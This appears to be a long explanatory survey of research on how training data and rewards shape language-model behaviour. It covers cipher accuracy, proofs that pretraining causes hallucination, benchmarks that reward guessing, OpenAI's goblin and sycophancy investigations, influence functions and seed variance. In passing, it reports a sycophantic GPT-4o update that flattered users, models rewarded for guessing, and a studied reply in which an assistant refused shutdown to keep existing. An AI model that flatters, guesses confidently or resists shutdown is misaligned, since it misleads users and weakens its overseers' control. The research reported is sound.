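Some results fit less well. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may differ from C4, but outsiders cannot check this. In one sentence, GPT-4 also replaced "decision" with "decryption", a much rarer word. McCoy and colleagues accept that the prior probability of the output cannot explain this error. The word probably came from the instructions, which mentioned ciphers.

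### What changes when a model reasons first

GPT-4's scores are now out of date. It answered without reasoning first, while later models learn to work through a problem step by step before they answer. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show...*, gave some of the same tasks to an early example, OpenAI's o1, from September 2024. o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

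At first, task frequency had almost no effect on o1's accuracy. On acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version, which uses first letters, and 99.9% on the rare version, which uses second letters. The effect returned when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the letter "i". On ciphers and acronyms, o1 also wrote far more hidden reasoning for the rare version than for the common one, even where it got almost everything right in both, so some of the difficulty appeared as extra work instead of errors. On the other three types of task, it wrote about the same amount of reasoning for both versions.

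McCoy and colleagues see this as support for their approach, since o1 had both kinds of training and showed signs of both. That is reasonable, but the 2023 predictions were a stronger test. The approach predicts the direction in which each kind of training changes a model's behaviour but not the size of the change, so nobody could have used it to predict whether training on reasoning would remove the effect entirely. Models have improved greatly since o1, and the size of the effect in today's reasoning models is an open question.

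The latest work with the shift cipher uses small models that do not reason at length. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string contains no evidence for any shift, so the answers show the models' priors directly. All three models clearly preferred some shifts to others, and each had its own pattern. The general frequency of ciphers on the web would not alone explain such different patterns, so something more specific to each model's data or training must also play a part.

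### Why true data can still lead to false statements

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. False statements in the training data are one obvious cause of hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to false statements even if the data contain no errors. The proof also appears in the later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

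They divide all plausible statements into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in $\mathcal{E}$. They then imagine a true-or-false test. Half of its items are valid statements, as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The model can take this test if an examiner reads off its probabilities and counts a statement as "valid" when its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of wrong verdicts ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

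$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the share of real text that those statements make up.

Suppose a world has 1,000 people and its texts only state their birthdays, with each person's stated equally often. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The training text covers 800 of the people. A sensible model gives each of those 800 statements its correct probability of 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining probability of 0.2 evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people, so each gets 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the examiner rejects all 73,000, including the 200 that are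 true. Those 200 make up a tenth of the test. The model is perfectly calibrated, so the lower bound on its error rate is 2 × 0.1 − 1/364, or 0.197, and its actual error rate is 0.199.

The proof deals separately with the two kinds of wrong verdict. If the examiner accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice its share of the test. If the examiner rejects true statements that make up a share $q$ of real text, they account for $q/2$ of the test. A calibrated model also puts a total probability of $q$ on statements that fail the threshold. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of these are true, and each has a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less, so true statements account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that total and false statements make up the rest.

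A model could avoid all errors by repeating only the 800 birthdays in its training text. It would then assign a total probability of 1 to statements that make up only 0.8 of real text, so $\delta$ would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer require any errors. But such a model would be bad at predicting text, because it would assign zero probability to the other 200 true statements and its loss on them would be infinite.

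Pretraining tends not to produce such a model. Suppose one multiplies the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a common factor and rescales the total to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in the factor lowers the loss, so training has not reached a minimum, assuming the network can make such an adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this argument, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

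### Facts that appear only once

The example assumed a known number of people missing from the training text. In practice nobody knows this number, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing. The probability that the next item in a sample will be new is roughly the share of items that have appeared exactly once so far, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, sr. If a training text mentions birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of these mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once, the next mention has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

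For facts with no pattern to them, such as birthdays, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question, which is 364 for birthdays. They sum this up by writing that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The table shows how close the exact formula comes to this for a calibrated model with a singleton rate of 0.2.

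| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The number of birthdays mentioned only once matters in this result because it indicates how many birthdays the text does not mention at all. The result does not mean that models get the once-mentioned birthdays wrong, since a model may well have memorised them. Adding many "I don't know" answers to the training text does not help, because a calibrated model still has to give dates about as often as the text does.

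The result began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which considered statements without questions or the option of declining to answer. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), Miao and Kearns found in simulations that changing the share of novel facts in the training set changes the hallucination rate as predicted. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated learning procedure has an error rate almost as low as the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

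The theory separates facts like these from patterns that a model can learn. The *Nature* version lists grammar, spelling and politeness among these patterns. The theory also fits the observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since texts mention them often. Invented book and article references are harder for the theory to explain, because publications usually appear in many places and their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues reply that the bound is only a minimum, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. They prove a similar bound for models that cannot represent the right answer. For example, an old-fashioned model that saw only the previous two words would see "out of" whether the sentence began "She was completely out of" or "He was completely out of", so it could not tell whether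 "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences began with "She" and half with "He", it would be wrong at least half the time.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) describes two other groups of theorists. One derives hallucinations from the limits of what any program can compute, and the other derives them from the information a network loses when it compresses knowledge into its weights. Compression seems to explain invented references more naturally than gaps in the data do.

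### Tests that reward guessing

The bound applies to pretrained models, and post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while declining to answer earns none, so a model scores better by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and the tenth gave very little.

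On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. For $t$ = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. With an 80% chance, it would average 0.2 points and should answer.

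Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With ordinary scoring, this method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. It also did slightly better when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, but in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined, so the results are not fully comparable. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

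### Objections and replies

*Innovation* (2026) objects that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true. The later version instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, but doesn't specify how to tell them apart.

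Not all wrong answers come from gaps in the data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can also reproduce common human misconceptions, which is different from guessing. Kalai and colleagues agree that errors in the training text are a further cause, and argue that real models should therefore have higher error rates than their bound.

The LessWrong post *paper close reading why language models hallucinate* questions the claims about both stages of training, though its author had read only the paper's abstract and introduction. The author suspects that the link between generating and classifying may be almost trivial, because such general theories often reveal little about modern networks. The author also suggests that human or automatic graders in post-training may reward falsehoods because they fail to spot them, and asks why, if benchmarks encourage guessing,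 the leading models hallucinate less as their benchmark scores rise. When the author repeated the birthday question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 answered that they did not know. DeepSeek's model gave a wrong date three times, but declined to answer when the question explicitly offered that option.

This progress does not contradict the bound. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for calibrated, pretrained models, and that a program with a list of known answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else. The progress does weaken their claim about benchmarks. They prove that guessing raises the expected score, but the proof does not show whether companies train and choose their models to maximise that score. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA, so developers do sometimes give up a little accuracy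 for fewer errors. DeepSeek's response to the reworded question, however, supports the idea that clearer instructions reduce guessing.

### How the network gets there

Both derivations predict when errors should be common without describing the steps inside the network. McCoy and colleagues expect a model to behave as if it combined a likelihood with a prior, but they do not claim that it calculates either. Their analysis is at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns the problem a system solves and not its method. The bound of Kalai and colleagues holds for any program that assigns probabilities to statements, so it cannot show whether a network got a birthday wrong because it had never stored the date or because it failed to retrieve it. Nor does it explain why a network declines to answer about one unknown name and invents a date for another,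 a difference that *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) traces to a circuit. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai's birthday as 1 January on one attempt and 15 June on another. The theory gave reason to expect a wrong date, but no reason to expect these two over any other wrong date.

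## Can a behaviour be traced to the data and rewards that produced it?

Developers can also start from a behaviour and work backwards to the data or rewards that caused it. OpenAI did this after goblins, gremlins and other creatures began to appear in its models' metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search in unusual detail. Unlike outsiders, the company could examine the training data, the rewards and the answers users received.

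### The goblin investigation

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not yet look alarming.

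Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy added hidden instructions to be playful and not too serious. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general fashion on the internet would have spread more evenly.

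The instructions explained some of this, since a model told to be playful will use more playful words. But mentions had also risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning, the training stage that uses rewards. Answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" were compared with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

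Even a slight preference can have a large effect over many updates. If an answer that mentions a goblin gets a reward of 0.7 and three others get 0.6, it beats the average by only 0.075, but the update still makes every word in it more probable, including "goblin".

The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, but OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training in answers written without them. It also described how the habit could spread further, because developers often reuse a model's answers as examples in later training. If some of the rewarded answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them, and it then produces more such answers for developers to reuse. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the example answers for GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre"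 and "pigeon" were overused, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

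OpenAI measured the concentration of goblins in Nerdy responses, the higher rewards, the parallel rise and the goblins in the example answers. The claims that the reward caused the habit and that the habit then spread to other answers are inferences from these measurements. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread. It does not report the most direct test, which would be to train the same model again without that reward.

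Training would explain the parallel rise if it had raised the score of "goblin" by a similar amount in every context, because adding a constant to a word's score multiplies a small probability by about the same factor whatever the context. But anything else that encouraged goblins both with and without the Nerdy instructions, such as a shared set of example answers, could have had the same effect. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, so those instructions cannot have directly caused its mentions of goblins.

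The comparison of rewards also does not show whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or other playful features that the answers containing them may have had. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with another word in otherwise identical answers and scoring both versions.

Nobody has explained why the habit involved these creatures. A reward for playfulness could as easily have favoured other words, such as "pirate". Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already writes at least occasionally, so something in the earlier training must have made goblins likely enough to appear. If they were slightly more common than other playful words at first, the gap could then have grown, but OpenAI reports no evidence on whether this happened.

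OpenAI had a harder case a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an "early assessment" that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Flattery can't be measured by counting a single word, and this account contains no comparison of rewards like the one for goblins. Results from OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. If the flattery appeared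 only because several changes were combined, reversing any one of them might have prevented it, so there may be no correct way to divide the blame among them.

### Estimating the effect of one training example

Data attribution tries to answer such questions for individual training examples. The direct method is to remove an example, train the model again and compare the two models, but that takes a full training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. If training has reached a minimum of the loss, adding one more example $z$ changes a quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of an answer, by about

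$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\theta$ denotes the trained weights. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ describes how the new example pushes on the weights. The Hessian, $H$, records the curvature of the average training loss. Where the curvature is strong, the other examples limit how far the weights move, so dividing by it gives the actual distance. The gradient $\nabla f$ converts that movement into a change in the answer.

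Suppose a tiny model has a single weight and predicts only whether a metaphor contains a goblin. Ten of its 100 training metaphors do, so the trained model gives a goblin a probability of 0.1. The curvature is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The gradient of the log-probability of a goblin is 0.9, and the gradient of the loss on one more goblin metaphor is −0.9. The formula predicts that adding this metaphor will raise the log-probability by 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.09 / 100 = 0.09. Retraining on all 101 metaphors raises the probability to 11/101, which increases the log-probability by 0.085.

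The formula extends a straight line from the trained model, so it works only for small changes. For 100 added goblin metaphors, it predicts that the log-probability will rise by 9, which would put the probability above 800, while retraining gives 0.55.

### Influence functions in large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, whereas the largest model in earlier work had 300 million. For the largest model, $H$ would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so they used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from smaller tables. They left out the weights that control attention. They also searched only part of the training text, usually at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, because computing gradients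 for all of it would have taken as much computation as pretraining.

Real training also stops before it reaches a minimum, and many sets of weights may do equally well. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated how the weights would change if one lowered the loss on a passage while keeping the weights and outputs close to their original values. They tested their estimates against this change rather than against the results of retraining. They expected the method to miss larger reorganisations, such as the formation of a circuit.

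One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared words like "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. In a model with 52 billion weights, the top passage came from a science-fiction story about a ship's computer whose crew is leaving it behind, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models consistently showed more abstract connections like these.

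However, a passage's influence depended heavily on its word order. Grosse and colleagues made up the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." Passages that mentioned the office before the name strongly influenced the model's ability to complete this sentence. Passages that put the name first had much less influence, and deleting the office from them made no difference, so the little influence they had came from the name alone.

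No single passage accounted for much of a typical answer. A passage with an influence of 1 would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely, and no passage reached that level for any of the eight answers plotted. In the model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* describes this as falling between piecing together a few examples and drawing equally on millions. For famous quotations, however, the most influential passages always contained the quotation.

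These results cover only pretraining, so they help explain how a model became able to produce a reply, but not why post-training made that reply more or less likely. A full account of the goblins would need to explain both.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to test whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers they have seen. They ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual and 40 reasoning answers from each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights.

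The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, perhaps because the larger model's questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, the answer appeared only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Gaps in the five million documents don't fully explain this, because Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents ranked outside the top 500.

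Documents that influenced the answer to one reasoning question tended to influence answers to others of the same type. Many showed how to do the calculation. When the larger model worked out the slope of a line, for instance, the 100 most influential documents always included a method, in code or in mathematics. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many documents instead of looking up results.

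Ruis and colleagues had only a sample of the training text, so the models may instead rely on rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were clearly relevant. They also tried control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. They did not examine post-training data.

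### Why a similar passage need not be a cause

A simpler way to look for sources is to search the training data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts at each word of the answer, finds the longest sequence from there that also appears in the training data, and discards any match contained in a longer one. A sentence about Celine Dion's early career, for example, breaks up into several such matches.

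Exact matching can miss a source that differs only slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code leaves only short matches that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

A training page that perfectly matches a model's sentence may also have had no effect on it, because the model might have written the same sentence after learning the fact from hundreds of other pages. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the causal influence that attribution is meant to find from shared wording. The desert passage that influenced the reply about shutdown shared little wording with it, so a text search would have missed the passage.

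Gradient-based methods can also make this mistake. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a finished model further on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. These facts could not have been in the model's earlier training data, so the researchers knew the true sources. They also added misleading documents, which copied the wording of the test questions but described a different function.

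TRAK, a popular method, found about 90% of the sources when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, and almost none with the misleading documents. The share found by EK-FAC fell less sharply with repetition, from 70% to 45%. Most of the evidence in a document was in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole document hid it. Scoring only the strongest tokens and changing the loss used for the gradients added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of sources found.

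An ordinary keyword search did well in these tests because each function had a unique name. Similar wording can therefore be a good clue to which training data taught the model a fact when that fact contains a rare word, but a behaviour such as a friendly tone has no such word to search for.

### Do the predictions match retraining?

The best test of an attribution method is to remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model and check whether its outputs change as the method predicted. Researchers usually report the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results.

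Chance makes this test difficult, because training twice on the same data with different seeds also changes the outputs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared the two sources of variation. For an image classifier, the variance caused by the seed was 3.43 times the variance caused by removing different data. For GPT-2 the ratio was 0.39. If $\lambda$ is this ratio and $R$ the number of training runs averaged for each set of data, the noise multiplies the ordinary correlation by

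$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 on the image classifier with one run for each set, and 0.77 with five. Such tests need so many runs that they are limited to small models.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoided the problem by fixing the seed and the order of the data, and asked how one specific model would have turned out rather than how new models would turn out on average. Their method gives each training example an importance $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is used normally and 0 if it is left out. It then works backwards through every training update to calculate how the final output depends on each $w_i$. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such calculation is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data.

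The effect of a training example can depend on the order in which the model sees the examples. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway to the value of the next example. With the examples 4 and 6, the weight moves to 2 and then to 4. Without the 4 it would end at 3, and without the 6 it would end at 2, so leaving out the 4 changes the result by 1 and leaving out the 6 changes it by 2. In the opposite order, the weight ends at 3.5, and the effects are 0.5 for the 4 and 1.5 for the 6. The 4 therefore has twice as large an effect when it comes first.

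Ilyas and Engstrom's predictions were nearly perfect when they removed 1% of the training data, while existing methods did little or no better than chance on a language model. Accuracy fell as they removed more, because the prediction is again linear. Explaining each output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and the method often requires changing the training procedure so that small changes in the data have smooth effects.

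The language models in these tests had already gone through pretraining. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on small models that learned arithmetic from scratch on a mixture of web text and sums. Over the full training run, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting this growth kept the scores finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining. The method worked when the researchers trained a saved version of the model for a few more steps and applied the method only to those steps.

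| Study | Training covered | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, full run | 0.96 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Further training of Gemma, two billion weights | 0.97 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million weights, windows of 100 steps | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86 million weights, window of 400 steps | −0.08 |
| Lee and colleagues | 86 million weights, full run of 30,518 steps | 0.17 and 0.22 |

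The 400-step window also used less text in each update, so its length may not be the only reason the method failed there. Even where the method worked, its ranking of passages applied only to that run. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the learning rule or the amount of text in each update, the new ranking was almost uncorrelated with the old one. Nobody has shown that attribution can accurately predict the effect of removing documents from the whole pretraining of a large model.

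### Effects without a single source

Even better methods would not always trace a behaviour to a few documents. Suppose 50 documents state a fact, and a model would learn it from any one of them. Removing one document would have no effect, but removing all 50 would stop the model from learning the fact. The documents are clearly responsible as a group, but there is no good way to single out one of them.

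One alternative is to divide the credit for an output exactly, without considering what removing an example would do. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proved that a trained network's output equals its output before training, plus a contribution from every combination of training example, weight and training step, plus a term for weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights. In three small networks, the sum reproduced every decision. For the smaller Olmo 3, there would be about 10¹⁶ combinations of weight and step alone, before counting the training documents. *ExPLAIND* makes such sums manageable by adding up the terms in groups, such as layers or stages of training.

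A training example's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it. In the case with the values 4 and 6, each update moved the weight by 2, so each example contributed 2 to the total of 4. Removing the first example would have lowered the result by only 1, because the second update would then have moved the weight by 3. Both figures are correct, but only the removal figure predicts what happens if a developer deletes the example.

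Studying groups of data can give simpler and more reliable answers than studying individual passages. Lee and colleagues wrote their arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single sums, explanations in words and computer code. They then continued training with one format left out at a time, using three different seeds for each. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Without the single sums it solved 126, and removing either of the other formats made little difference. The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, so the model may have needed those examples partly to learn how to set out an answer. Individual worked examples were unusually common among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages, even though the model solved no test problems when they were all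 removed.

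## Does the same training recipe always produce the same behaviour?

When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed of their small arithmetic models, different training passages were the most influential. Developers rarely have a reason to prefer one seed to another, but if the seed affects how the finished model behaves, the recipe cannot fully explain that behaviour. Researchers check whether it does by training the same model with several seeds.

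### When two rules fit equally well

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds always appear in nature and cars in cities. A program can label all of them correctly using either the shape of the object or the background. More photographs from the same source would not show which rule the program uses, because the two rules give different answers only for something like a bird on a city street.

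A model with two weights shows how chance can decide between such rules. Let $s$ be 1 for the shape of a bird and −1 for the shape of a car, and let $b$ be 1 for a natural background and −1 for a city. The model calculates

$$z = w_1 s + w_2 b$$

and answers "bird" if $z$ is positive. In every training photograph $s = b$, so the loss depends only on $w_1 + w_2$, and each update changes both weights by the same amount. The difference $w_1 - w_2$ therefore keeps its starting value throughout training.

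Suppose one seed starts the weights at 0.2 and −0.2, another starts them at −0.2 and 0.2, and training adds 3 to each. With the usual formula for turning a score into a probability, both models assign 99.8% probability to the right label for every training photograph. For a bird on a city street, $s = 1$ and $b = -1$, so the score is $w_1 - w_2$. The first model gets 0.4 and answers "bird", while the second gets −0.4 and answers "car". Someone who knows the recipe but not the seed cannot predict the answer. A few training photographs of birds in cities would have led both models to answer "bird".

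### Early evidence from image classifiers and BERT

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in many practical systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic, in which the number of infected people at first grows at a daily rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people each patient infects per day and $D$ is the number of days a patient stays infectious. This rate is 0.3 both when $\beta$ = 1.3 and $D$ = 1 and when $\beta$ = 0.35 and $D$ = 20, so early case numbers fit both pairs of values. The standard epidemic model then predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair,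 and 58% with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained each system several times with different seeds and checked that the results agreed on an ordinary test. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Besides image classifiers, they tested BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and developers then trained it further for a single task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT with five seeds, then trained each of the five models further with 20 seeds.

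One task was to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. The stress test compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some models, the gap between the two scores closely followed the share of women in each profession in the United States, but in others the link was much weaker.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found an even larger effect. They trained 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. A model can often get this task right by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer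 visited the doctor".

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of BERT, McCoy and colleagues | 83.6% to 84.8% correct | Subject and object swapped: 0% to 66.2% correct |
| 50 image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 100 BERT models for sentence similarity, D'Amour and colleagues | Correlation with human scores: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each profession: 0.3 to 0.7 |
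| 100 BERT models for pronouns, D'Amour and colleagues | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

On the ordinary test, pairs of McCoy's 100 copies gave the same label to an average of 93.1% of the examples. The seed mattered mainly where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Even there, the copies scored about the same as each other on five of the six categories of trick question.

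Developers could not have used the ordinary test to find the models that relied least on gender. In the similarity task, the rank correlation between a model's ordinary score and its reliance on gender was only 0.21. Seeds can disagree in this way when the data do not determine which cue a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases in which the data reward the wrong cue. For example, one program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict the diagnosis, so one would expect every seed to produce a model that used them.

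Some differences between runs arise only because a small test gives noisy scores. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT, scored on a small test of paraphrases. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but only an estimated 0.21 points would have remained on an unlimited test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Test noise cannot explain the range from 0% to 66.2% among McCoy's copies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work also found that these copies fell into two groups, one that used grammar and one that relied on shared words, in separate valleys of the loss.

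### Language models with different seeds

BERT is small by today's standards, and its developers trained each copy for one narrow task. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared transformers that predict the next token, using ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed the starting weights and the order of the data.

Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on standard tests, and they improved at the same points in training. The exceptions were two of the largest models, whose loss had suddenly spiked during training. But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

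$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa reached about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a test with four options and evenly spread guesses, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Small models are unsure about many questions, so a slight difference in probabilities can change the answer they choose.

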